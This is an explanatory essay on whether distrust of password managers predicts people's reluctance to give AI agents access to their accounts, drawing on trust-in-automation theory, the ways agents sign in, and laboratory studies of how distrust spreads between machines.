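# Does distrust of password managers predict reluctance to give AI agents account access?

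## Logins, password managers and AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, using websites, programs and accounts. If a traveller asks an agent to move a flight from Friday to Saturday, it can look up Saturday's flights on public pages, but it needs access to the traveller's airline account to change the booking, so it stops and requests a login. The traveller must then decide whether to let software act inside an account that may hold a passport number, a payment card and several years of air miles. Companies expect such requests to become routine. 1Password, which sells software for storing logins, already advertises a service that lets an agent log in to a customer's airline and Airbnb accounts to book a trip.

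According to research on trust in automation, people neglect useful tools they distrust, and distrust is one of the reasons people give for avoiding password managers. Distrust may also explain why some people refuse to give their logins to AI agents that ask for them, and these may be the same people who avoid password managers.

### Credentials and the software that stores them

A credential is whatever proves to a website who a person is. Most are passwords. Many sites also ask for a one-time code, a short number that comes by text message or from an app and soon expires. Some accept a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a person's device or in their password manager, so there is nothing to type or read out to anyone else. Once a site has accepted a credential, it places a small file called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. The signed-in period is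 called a session. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, pointed out in August 2026 that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or a second factor such as a one-time code.

A password manager offers to save a person's username and password when they first sign in to a site, and enters them on later visits. Most managers can also generate long random passwords, so people don't have to reuse one they can remember. They also offer some protection against fraud. For example, 1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches the web address saved with it, so a look-alike page at another address should not receive the login.

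Some password managers come with a browser or a phone. Google Password Manager is part of Chrome, and Google's *Manage passwords in Chrome* describes a single switch that controls whether Chrome offers to save passwords and passkeys. Other managers are separate products that a person has to choose, install and often pay for. 1Password, for example, has its own desktop app, account password and browser extension. Someone can start using a built-in manager by clicking "Save" a few times, with no particular opinion of it, but almost everyone who sets up a separate one does so deliberately. Use of a built-in manager is therefore rather weak evidence of trust, and a survey that counts all managers together will obscure how use relates to trust.

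### Five routes into an account

Access delegation means letting an agent act inside one's account, by whatever technical route. There are at least five.

The crudest method is to type the password into the chat. The agent can then do nearly anything the traveller could do with the password, and the only reliable way to withdraw access is to change it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that OpenAI has since retired, advised users against this, and 1Password (2026) warned that a copy of the password gets saved for next time. Still, *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, though it offers no figures.

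In a takeover, the agent pauses at the login page and the user signs in by hand. The retired ChatGPT agent captured no screenshots while the user was in control. Its successor, ChatGPT Work, brings up a login screen, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the model never sees what the user enters there. The agent then works inside the signed-in session, which may stay open for later tasks until the user signs out or deletes the browser's data. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* still stated that this remote browser could not sign in to websites at all; that changed on August 25. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to a site that used a simple username and password, but ran into security measures on some other sites and frozen login panels elsewhere.

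Other agents need no credential, because they run in a browser where the user has already signed in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that lets the company's model, Claude, read pages, click, type and fill in forms on such sites. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, its agent can access the same sites as the user. One decision can therefore give an agent access to many accounts, although Anthropic also lets users approve one site at a time. Both companies have users confirm sensitive steps such as purchases. Users can withdraw access by turning the agent off in the browser's settings, removing the extension or signing out of the sites concerned.

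A limited access token lets an agent use part of an account without receiving the password. The traveller signs in on the airline's own page and agrees to a list of permissions, and the airline issues the agent's software a token that covers only those permissions. A token for reading bookings, for example, would not let the agent change them. The usual standard is OAuth, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes it as the main way for agents to connect to consumer services such as email. The user can revoke the token or wait for it to expire, but the agent may already have passed part of its authority to other agents, and South calls the problem of revoking access for all of them largely unsolved. Tokens can also leak, and anyone who obtains an ordinary one can use it. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

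Finally, in a vault-filled login, the password manager enters the password for the agent without revealing it to the model. 1Password introduced this for Claude in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and in October it named Meta, OpenAI and several other companies as partners for a wider version. With Claude, the user approves each request. The agent receives the title, username and web address of the approved login, and the permission expires when the agent's session ends, or after nine hours at most. In Google's version, permission for Gemini to sign in to a site stays on a list until the user deletes it. In either case, withdrawing permission prevents the next login, but a session already open on the airline's website continues until someone signs out or the site ends it.

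Except for the token, all of these routes give the agent a full session. They differ much more in how well they protect the password than in what the agent can do afterwards. 1Password says its guarantees cover the sign-in but not the agent's behaviour on the website, and lists this among the risks it accepts. Two people can therefore refuse the same request for quite different reasons. A vault-filled login addresses much of the worry about the password, but it does little for someone who worries about what the agent will do with the booking.

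### Impersonation and delegated authority

An agent that signs in with the traveller's password is impersonating the traveller, and the airline's computers cannot tell the two apart. If the agent moves a flight by mistake, the airline's records show the change as the customer's own. South, writing for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards, describes the result as a black hole for accountability.

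With delegated authority, the agent acts under a permission that the service records separately. The token identifies both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. The airline could then log that a particular agent changed the booking on the traveller's behalf. It could also set narrower limits for the agent than for the customer, and revoke the agent's access without locking the customer out. A token that limits an agent's access does not automatically allow all this, because it may still identify only the user.

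*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard set out by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in 2020, already covers tokens of both kinds. But many consumer agents click and type on the screen as a person would, so they never use the channel through which a service issues and checks such tokens. Work on credentials made for agents is at an early stage. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue agents their own credentials and bind them to a user's identity. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal from November, would keep an agent's keys in hardware, have the person sign a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and tie every recorded action to both the credential and the person who authorised it.

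For the traveller, the distinction affects who is responsible for a mistake. Google tells users of its browser agent that they are responsible for its actions, including unexpected purchases. If the agent rebooks a flight for the wrong Saturday, the airline has a record of a valid login and a confirmed change, and the traveller may struggle to show that anything else happened. A person could decline to delegate because of this accountability without doubting the agent's competence or the safety of the password.

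### Trust, reliance and under-delegation

Automation researchers define trust as the attitude that a system will serve a person's goals when that person is uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system. The two often go together, but a traveller whose flight leaves in the morning may give an agent the login despite serious doubts, and someone with no doubts may never get around to it.

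People can also decline to give an agent account access because they misunderstand what it is asking. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try two commercial agents for the first time. One participant was wary and said, "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information". Another, whom the agent had asked to take over and sign in, thought it was handing the whole job back. In a usage log, a refusal caused by that misunderstanding would look the same as one caused by distrust.

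Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is for a given task. The same agent might be adequate for reading out a departure time but a poor choice for accepting a fare difference of several hundred dollars. Researchers use "disuse" for failing to use automation that would help, and "misuse" for relying on automation more than it deserves. The corresponding errors with account access are under-delegation, refusing an agent access when its real benefits outweigh its real risks, and over-delegation, granting access when they do not.

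Calling a refusal under-delegation requires an estimate of the benefits and risks that does not come from the person who refused. It is not enough that the agent could have done the job. Anthropic advises users to keep its browser extension away from banking, health records and anything involving credentials, so a customer who does so is following Anthropic's advice.

### The question in two parts

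The first part is whether the trust-in-automation framework predicts access delegation. To show that it does, researchers would need to measure people's trust in a particular agent before they decide, and find that those who grant it access trust it more than those who refuse, when the agent, the account and the access route are the same for everyone. The difference should remain after controlling for how useful people think the agent is and how much trouble the sign-in takes. Actual grants of access are better evidence than statements about what people would do, and an experiment showing that raising or lowering trust changes access in the same direction would be better still. The framework also makes a stronger claim, that distrust causes people to miss out on real benefits. Evidence for that would have to come from tasks where the agent is demonstrably worth using.

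The second part of the question is whether people who distrust password managers more also grant AI agents less access. No published study appears to have tested this link directly. Showing it would require data on both from the same people, because those who avoid password managers and those who refuse agents may barely overlap, even if both groups are large. A study would also need to measure distrust itself rather than avoidance, since people go without a password manager for other reasons, such as never having thought about one.

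If distrust of password managers does predict reluctance to give AI agents account access, there are two possible explanations. Some people may have a low trust propensity, meaning they are generally less inclined to trust machines before knowing a particular one, which would lower their opinion of both password managers and agents. Or there may be trust transfer, in which distrust of one system carries over to another. A better experience with password managers would make people more willing to give an agent account access only if there is trust transfer.

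Distrust of password managers could also predict more willingness to give agents access. A devoted user of a password manager may guard credentials closely and refuse to share them with an agent, while someone who distrusts such software and keeps passwords in a notebook may copy one into the chat without much thought. When logins are filled from a password manager's vault, people without a password manager can't delegate that way, whatever their attitude to agents. A study that looked only at vault-filled logins would therefore find that people who avoid password managers delegate less, even if they trusted agents as much as anyone else.

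## What the theory of trust in automation predicts

The theory grew out of research on people who supervise machines at work, such as pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. These people can often choose between automatic and manual control, and they sometimes choose badly. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004) begin their review *Trust in automation* with cases like these, and argue that both kinds of error depend partly on how much people trust the machine.

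### How the theory developed

According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir was the first researcher to argue, in 1987 and 1994, that trust in a machine develops much as trust in a person does. Muir combined two earlier accounts of trust between people. Barber had divided trust into three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will perform their roles competently, and that they will put others' interests first where duty requires it. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had studied close relationships and described trust as growing from predictability through dependability to faith. A traveller might expect an agent to find the right Saturday flight, which is a matter of competence, and not to favour an airline that pays the agent's maker a commission, which is closer to duty. The order of Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's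 stages is doubtful for machines. Muir's later experiments with Moray suggested that faith comes first, while Lee found that dependability generally mattered most throughout.

Parasuraman and Riley set out the terms misuse and disuse in 1997, along with use and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without considering the effect on the people who have to work with the result. An airline would abuse automation, for example, if it replaced its booking page with an agent and left customers to find the mistakes.

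Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and these are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose an agent checks login pages for fraud, and one page in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the agent catches every fraud but wrongly flags 1% of honest pages, it will flag about eleven pages in 1,000, ten of them honest. A user may soon ignore the warnings or give up on the agent. Parasuraman and Riley also wrote that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether someone uses automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ so much that prediction is difficult.

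Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs lead to trust, trust leads to an intention, and the intention leads to reliance. A traveller might believe that an agent usually finds the right flight, so they trust it and decide to give it access. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of setting up the automation also affect that decision. The sign-in can still fail afterwards, for example if the airline asks for a one-time code and the traveller's phone has no signal. A study in which sign-ins often fail could therefore find little connection between trust and access, even if trust shaped every decision.

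Some researchers use "trust" to mean an intention rather than an attitude. In Wisniewski and colleagues' example of a navigation system, trust as an attitude is the view that the system will probably get the driver there on time, and trust as an intention is the willingness to follow its route. Fike and colleagues add that people may keep relying on an AI system while their trust in it fluctuates. A survey question such as "Would you let an agent into your email account?" measures an intention, so if researchers count the answer as a measure of trust, they can't also use it to show that trust predicts willingness to give access.

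Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed studies published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers, which Jieun Lee describes in detail. Dispositional trust, which is much the same as trust propensity, varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, mood and perceived risk. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, including its reputation and experience with similar technology, and keeps changing as the person uses the system. A bad experience with a password manager would affect learned trust in an agent only if the person regards the two as similar.

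### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine. Performance is what the machine does, especially how reliably it has achieved the person's goals so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended. In trust between people, purpose corresponds to goodwill. A machine has no goodwill of its own, so people have to judge its designers' intentions.

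An agent can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. It might change flights without a mistake but keep a copy of the password, which is a fault of process. Or it might handle the password perfectly but come from a company that wants the traveller's purchase history for advertising, which raises a doubt about purpose. Having a password manager fill in the login removes one worry about process but doesn't address doubts about the company's motives.

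People who haven't used a system have no record of its performance, so they have to base their trust on something else. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who read a description of what the automation was for started with high trust in its purpose. Trust based on several grounds also tends to be more robust than trust based on one.

These distinctions affect how likely distrust of password managers is to carry over to agents. Someone who gave up a password manager because it kept filling in the wrong boxes has a complaint about performance that has little bearing on agents, but someone who thinks no company should hold all their passwords has an objection that also applies to many agents. If a questionnaire's only question about trust were "How much do you trust password managers?", these two people would get the same low score. This would make it harder to see any link between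 distrust of password managers and reluctance to give agents access among people like the second.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe two kinds of poorly calibrated trust: overtrust, which exceeds the machine's capabilities and may lead to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of them and may lead to disuse. Identifying distrust in this sense requires knowing how capable the machine is. Surveys can usually measure only low trust, which may be appropriate if an agent is unreliable.

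Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of seat changes but only 65% of multi-stop bookings. If the two tasks are equally common, a traveller who expects an 80% success rate for each is right on average, but will be too reluctant to delegate seat changes and too ready to delegate multi-stop bookings.

Specificity has two forms. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function of a system according to how well that function works. With high temporal specificity, the person's trust changes as the system changes, for example when an update makes an agent worse.

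Many people's trust in agents is probably functionally specific. They might let an agent read their bookings but not buy anything. Of the five access routes, only a limited token makes it easy to allow one and not the other. Someone who refuses full access may therefore trust the agent with most of what it needs to do, but a study that offers only all-or-nothing access would record that person the same way as someone who does not trust it at all.

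### Trust and self-confidence

The alternative to automation is usually doing the task by hand, so trust in the machine only partly determines whether people use it. In 1992 Lee and Moray suggested a model in which operators choose between automatic and manual control according to their trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in controlling the system themselves. John D. Lee examined both attitudes in four experiments for a dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*.

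Under this theory, people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to do the task themselves when their self-confidence is higher. Suppose two travellers both rate an agent 6 out of 10 at changing flights. One rates their own ability at 4 and hands the task over, while the other rates theirs at 9 and keeps it, so trust alone would not predict which of them delegates.

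Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See mention a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own performance and did exactly as well.

The rule needs some adjustment for online accounts. In a process plant, the automatic controller may do the job better than the operator, but most travellers can change a flight themselves and would use an agent to save time. Read strictly, the rule predicts that they would almost always refuse the agent, yet people hand over tasks they can do themselves when they are busy. Workload and effort, which Lee and See include alongside trust and self-confidence, have to explain this. Self-confidence also needs to be divided in two, because a person can be confident about changing the flight without being confident about keeping the password safe, or the reverse.

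People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they see little of what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. Lee and See suggest that a slight difference in predisposition might lead one person to try the automation and another to work manually, and that their trust then diverges further. The problem is worst with automation that carries out actions, because people can't watch it work unless they rely on it. An AI agent is a partial exception, because a cautious traveller can watch it search for flights on public pages before deciding whether to share a login, though this reveals little about how it behaves inside an account.

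### When refusal is a mistake

Whether a refusal counts as under-delegation depends on the stakes as well as the chance of misuse. Suppose that giving an agent access saves a user $4 worth of effort, and that a misuse of the account would cost $2,000. Granting access is worthwhile only if the expected loss is less than $4, which means the chance of misuse must be below 4/2,000, or 0.2%.

A user who fears a 1% chance of misuse expects to lose 20 dollars for a gain of 4, and refuses. If the true chance is 0.05%, the expected loss is 1 dollar, so refusing is under-delegation and costs the user 3 dollars on average. If the true chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is 10 dollars, and refusing is sound judgment because it leaves the user 6 dollars better off on average. The user overestimated the risk in both cases, by a factor of twenty in the first and two in the second.

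The same user might accept if the bank refunded all but 200 dollars of any loss. Access would then be worthwhile at any risk below 2%, so someone who feared a 1% risk should agree, even though their trust in the agent had not changed. The calculation assumes that people care only about average gains and losses, but someone who could not pay the rent after losing 2,000 dollars has good reason to demand a risk lower than 0.2%.

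Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish appraisal errors, in which people misjudge the options, from action errors, in which they knowingly choose the worse one. The user who thinks the risk is 1% when it is 0.05% has made an appraisal error, and accurate information about the risk should help. A user who accepts that the risk is 0.05% and agrees that access is worth it, but refuses anyway, would be making an action error, and raising this user's trust might not change the decision.

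Experience won't easily correct a user's estimate of the risk of misuse. Over 100 separate uses, a user facing a 0.5% risk each time has about a 61% chance of seeing no misuse at all. At a risk of 0.05%, the chance is about 95%. Most users would therefore see no misuse in either case, even though giving access is worthwhile only at the lower risk. People can learn from their own use whether an agent picks the right flights, but to judge the risk of rare and serious harm they have to depend on tests, news reports and the company's reputation.

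### Distrust and lack of understanding

According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. People who don't know exactly how an agent will behave therefore need to use trust to decide whether to give it access, and their level of trust can lead them to accept as easily as to refuse.

Lack of understanding can still reduce trust through the process ground, since people tend to trust automation more when they can follow how it works and its methods seem right for the job. But a good record or a trusted maker can make up for it. For example, a traveller who has never heard of OAuth may approve a token because the page carries Google's name. Understanding can also lead to refusal, as when a security engineer knows what the token permits and objects to it. Jieun Lee notes that people who have never used an automated system may lack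 an accurate idea of it and trust it too much or too little. So the theory predicts that people will underuse automation they distrust, but may either overuse or underuse automation they simply don't understand.

The remedies differ too. A clearer message might have been enough for the participant in Shome and colleagues' study who misread a sign-in request. An explanation should help someone who distrusts the agent only if it addresses their worry, and it could make them more reluctant. For example, a user who learns that the agent's session stays open after the task may then refuse access.

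Lee and See argue that the most reliable automation may be too complicated for people to judge, so a simpler, less capable system that people can trust appropriately may sometimes work better. For accounts, that might mean an agent that can read bookings and propose changes but leaves the final step to the customer.

### Criticism of calibration

Besides calibrated trust, researchers now also propose standards such as warranted trust, justified trust and appropriate reliance, which *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covers. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct. Calibration compares trust with trustworthiness, but users gain or lose money only through trusting behaviour.

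Good calibration doesn't guarantee the right decision, but it keeps the average loss from a wrong one small. In the 2,000-dollar example, granting access is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.2%. A user who estimates the risk at 0.19% when it is really 0.21% grants access when refusing would have been better, but this mistake loses only 20 cents on average. A user who estimates 1% when the risk is really 0.5% is much further off but correctly refuses. A decision is wrong only if the estimate and the true risk are on opposite sides of 0.2%, so the average loss can't exceed the error in the estimate multiplied by 2,000 dollars.

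A trust rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular chance of misuse, so researchers can use ratings to tell who trusts an agent more, but not who trusts it too little. They can instead ask people to estimate the risk directly, or test whether people rely more on agents known to be better. Neither method is easy to apply to misuse that happens once in 2,000 uses.

Well-calibrated trust in an agent may also become wrong over time, as developers update the agent, websites alter their pages, and attackers find new tricks. Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity allows for this, but only if users can tell that something has changed, and they often can't when misuse is rare. Purpose also complicates calibration. Lee and See's diagram plots trust against capability, but an agent can be highly capable while serving its maker's interests at the user's expense. One could count loyalty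 to the user as part of capability, but then a single success rate would no longer measure capability.

These objections matter most when researchers want to call a refusal a mistake, because they then need a standard of correct trust, or at least an estimate of the real benefits and risks. They don't need to know whether anyone's trust is calibrated to test whether people who trust an agent more give it more access.

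Another concern is that the theory originated in the workplace. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), who observed experienced rail operators in four signalling centres, noted that most research on trust in automation took place in laboratories. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, pointed out that even among studies of consumer technology, none had compared trust across domains. A plant operator has training and must get the milk pasteurised with or without automation, whereas a consumer can ignore an agent altogether and may never think about it long enough to form an opinion.

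### Four rival predictions

The theory gives no single answer to whether distrust of password managers should predict reluctance to give agents access. It supports at least four.

Distrust of password managers may carry over to AI agents because it reflects a general disposition. Lee and See accept that some people are more inclined to trust than others, and that this matters most when a situation is ambiguous, as a first request from an agent usually is. If so, people with low trust propensity should avoid password managers, refuse agents, and be wary of unrelated machines such as self-parking cars. The link could still be weak. If low trust propensity correlates at 0.4 with distrust of password managers and at 0.4 with distrust of agents, and nothing else connects the two, they will correlate with each other at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Dispositions are also only moderately stable. Scores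 on Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire about trust in other people, correlated at only 0.56 with the same people's scores seven months later.

Trust transfer could separately link distrust of password managers to reluctance to give agents account access. Lee and See describe how people judge by category, for example when they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. If people put password managers and agents into one category, such as software that wants their passwords, a breach at a password-manager company might reduce their trust in agents but should not affect their trust in self-parking cars.

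The second possibility is that distrust does not carry over, because trust is specific to each system. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in other, similar controllers that worked independently. Filling in passwords and rebooking flights are much less alike than two controllers in the same plant, so distrust may be even less likely to carry over between them. But the two systems are not independent when the agent relies on the password manager to log in. Someone who distrusts the password manager then has a reason to refuse that kind of login, even if they trust the agent completely.

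People may instead refuse both password managers and AI agents because they are confident in their own methods. Someone who trusts their memory or a notebook sees little need for a password manager, just as someone who is happy to change their own flights sees little need for an agent. This would link the two refusals only if the confidence is fairly general, because a good memory for passwords does not make anyone better at rebooking flights. If so, the link should disappear when researchers compare people who are equally confident. It should also be weaker for tasks that most people find difficult, such as claiming compensation from a foreign airline.

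Finally, people who avoid password managers may lack one way to give an agent access to their accounts. In Lee and See's sequence, this is an obstacle between intention and action, and it can exist without distrust. People who don't save passwords in their browser may also stay signed in to fewer sites, so an agent in that browser would have fewer accounts to use.

| Explanation | If the agent offers a route that needs no password manager | If people have a good experience with a password manager |
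|---|---|---|
| General disposition | The link remains | No change in willingness to give agents access |
| Trust specific to each system | No link | No change, except perhaps for vault-filled logins |
| Confidence in one's own methods | The link remains for tasks people do well themselves | No change unless they become less attached to their own methods |
| Missing route | The link disappears | They can now use vault-filled logins, but are no more willing to use other routes |

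With trust transfer, by contrast, a good experience would make people more willing to use any route.

Some of these effects could cancel each other out. Low trust propensity might make some people avoid both kinds of software, while devoted users of password managers might guard their logins too closely to share them with an agent. The overall correlation might then be close to zero even though trust affects both decisions.

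## Laboratory experiments on distrust and how it spreads

A survey may find that people who distrust a machine use it less, but that doesn't show which causes which. In a laboratory, researchers can make an automated aid fail for some people and work for others, then see who stops using it and whether the failure changes what people think of other machines. The evidence on whether trust or distrust spreads between machines comes from studies of cockpit gauges, robots, benefit calculations and chatbots, not password managers and AI agents.

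### Seeing a machine make mistakes

In an experiment Lee and Moray published in 1994, operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers and could take over from any of them. As Lee and Moray's earlier model predicted, the operators' choices generally depended on whether their trust in a controller exceeded their self-confidence. The difference between trust and self-confidence, combined with each operator's preference for manual or automatic control, accounted for about 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. But these operators were switching back and forth on a machine they had come to know, whereas a traveller who receives a first request from an agent has no such history with it.

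*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested the same idea on 240 people with a simulated AI assistant. Participants did ten items in each of three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. They answered each item themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

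People's odds of delegating to the AI rose by about half when they expected it to be 20 percentage points more accurate, and fell by about a quarter when their confidence in themselves was 20 points higher. On the first item of each task, however, self-confidence made no detectable difference. That item most resembles a first request for account access, so self-confidence may matter less for such requests than Lee and Moray's results suggest.

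In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University in Oklahoma searched photographs of terrain for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated detector. At first they assumed the detector was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong, for example because a shadow can look like a person. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. A company that explains why its password manager sometimes fills in the wrong box might therefore win back users whether or not the product works well.

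Some mistakes probably damage trust more than others. A study featured in *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, found that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems humans do, so they read too much into its failures on tasks that humans find easy. Typing a password into the right box is easy for a person, so a password manager that gets it wrong may lose more trust than the error warrants.

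### Trust propensity and experience

Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, had 255 students look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using it. The two sets of answers related so differently to other measures that Merritt and Ilgen treated them as two kinds of trust, one that people bring with them and one based on the machine's record.

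Experience with the aid did not bring everyone to the same opinion of it. After accounting for how the aid actually behaved, Merritt and Ilgen found that students' perceptions of it explained a further 52% of the variation in trust. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe early opinions of a new technology as vague and quick to change, and say they settle as people use it.

Biswas and colleagues compared people's propensity to trust automation with how accurate they expected an AI to be before they had seen it answer anything. For each extra point on a five-point propensity scale, people expected the AI's accuracy to be 8.4 percentage points higher. Someone who scores 4 would therefore expect the AI to be right about 17 percentage points more often than someone who scores 2. The difference per point was 7.3 percentage points after controlling for people's knowledge of AI and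 their enjoyment of thinking hard.

How quickly experience closes that gap depends on how firmly people hold their first opinion. Suppose two people start 17 points apart, and each gives their opinion the same weight as ten observed results. If they follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then after ten real results their starting opinions should count for 10/(10 + 10), or half, of their new opinions, leaving them 8.5 points apart. Participants in the experiment moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires, which would leave the two people almost 13 points apart.

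Participants in the experiment saw ten results within a few minutes, but a traveller might need several years to book ten trips with an agent. Someone who refuses the first request sees no results from inside the account. Trust propensity could therefore influence access decisions for much longer than it influences laboratory tasks, although its effect on a first decision is only moderate.

### Distrust of neighbouring devices

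If a car's adaptive cruise control fails, the driver may stop trusting only that feature or may also start to doubt the others. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, call the first reaction component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. They say it is unresolved which reaction is usual when a product has several automated parts.

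In Muir and Moray's experiments on a simulated process plant, operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of that component less, but their trust in separate components did not fall.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice found that distrust of one automated aid spread to another. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, which was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and participants could accept or ignore its advice. They trusted a perfectly reliable aid less when the other aid was unreliable. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice gave 36 people a similar task with two aids of differing reliability, and again participants did not judge each aid on its own.

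With only two gauges, the bad aid made up half the system, so participants had some reason to think poorly of the whole system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments in which the bad aid was a smaller part of the system. Rice and Geels used four gauges, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight, of which only one could be unreliable. Distrust still spread, more after false alarms than after missed faults. Workload can't fully explain the spread, because participants in the four-gauge experiment only had to watch the gauges. A more likely reason is that the aids looked alike and did the same job, unlike the components of a plant.

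Rice and colleagues then tested the idea on passengers and drivers. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Those who read about the fault also trusted other devices less, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second study, of 120 people and a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, had a similar result.

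These passengers may have been rational, since one maintenance crew may look after the whole aircraft. The same reasoning could apply to Google, which makes both a password manager and an agent for Chrome. A person who has seen Google's password manager lose a login has learned something about the company that will also look after the agent's access. That experience is much less relevant to an agent from another company.

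Rice and colleagues also tested which personal characteristics predict whether distrust spreads. Of about a dozen, including age, income and familiarity with automation, only negative feelings about automation failing predicted the loss of trust in devices that had not failed. Those feelings explained 21% of the variation in the aircraft study and 18% in the car study. But they are nearly the same thing as the loss of trust they predicted, and participants rated them after reading about the failure, which may have affected their answers. The analyses could also have missed effects of the other characteristics, because each included only about 50 or 60 people.

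### Similar tasks and shared categories

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, varied how similar the tasks were. Their 32 participants, mostly young adults from a university campus, watched a robot do household jobs or rode in a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw two tasks of one kind, such as picking up objects, and the robot either succeeded at both or failed at both. Before and after watching, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability to do three other tasks.

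After watching the household robot succeed or fail at a task, people trusted it almost equally with that task and another of the same kind, with an average difference of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. For a task of a different kind, such as finding its way to the door, the difference was 1.78 points. What people saw did change their trust in the robot for the other kind of task, but by less. Their general trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with their trust in it for tasks much like the ones they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of the other kind.

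Soh's participants judged the same robot each time, whereas a password manager and an agent do different jobs and are usually separate products. If similarity has the same effect with software, distrust should carry over only weakly from one to the other.

People who saw the car succeed were also more willing to trust it with easier manoeuvres than with harder ones. Failures seemed to reduce trust more for harder tasks, though this result was not statistically reliable. One participant reasoned that a robot that couldn't get round a stationary object would probably not manage to follow a moving person. If people think the same way about software, a password manager that works well will do little to increase their trust in an agent, because the agent's job looks harder, but one that fails could seriously damage that trust.

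People may also generalise because they see all AI systems as much the same. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In a typical study, people read that either an algorithm or a person working for one US state had miscalculated disability benefits. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person in another state was to make such mistakes, and the average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technology experts showed a similar difference, and knowing more about AI did not reduce it.

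These figures don't show how much the failure reduced trust, because every group read about a failure before rating the second algorithm. Participants may have thought algorithms more error-prone from the start. In a later study that addresses part of this problem, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms therefore had very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person. The first algorithm had failed just as badly in both versions, so the extra pessimism must have come from the belief that the two algorithms were alike.

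This is also the closest the researchers came to testing a shared maker, but they changed two things at once by telling participants both that the makers were different and that the algorithms were dissimilar. In another study, people generalised less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another (averages of 4.21 and 5.14), and they attributed the brand's mistake mostly to humans. Someone who blames a password manager's breach on careless staff may therefore see it as less relevant to an AI agent from another company.

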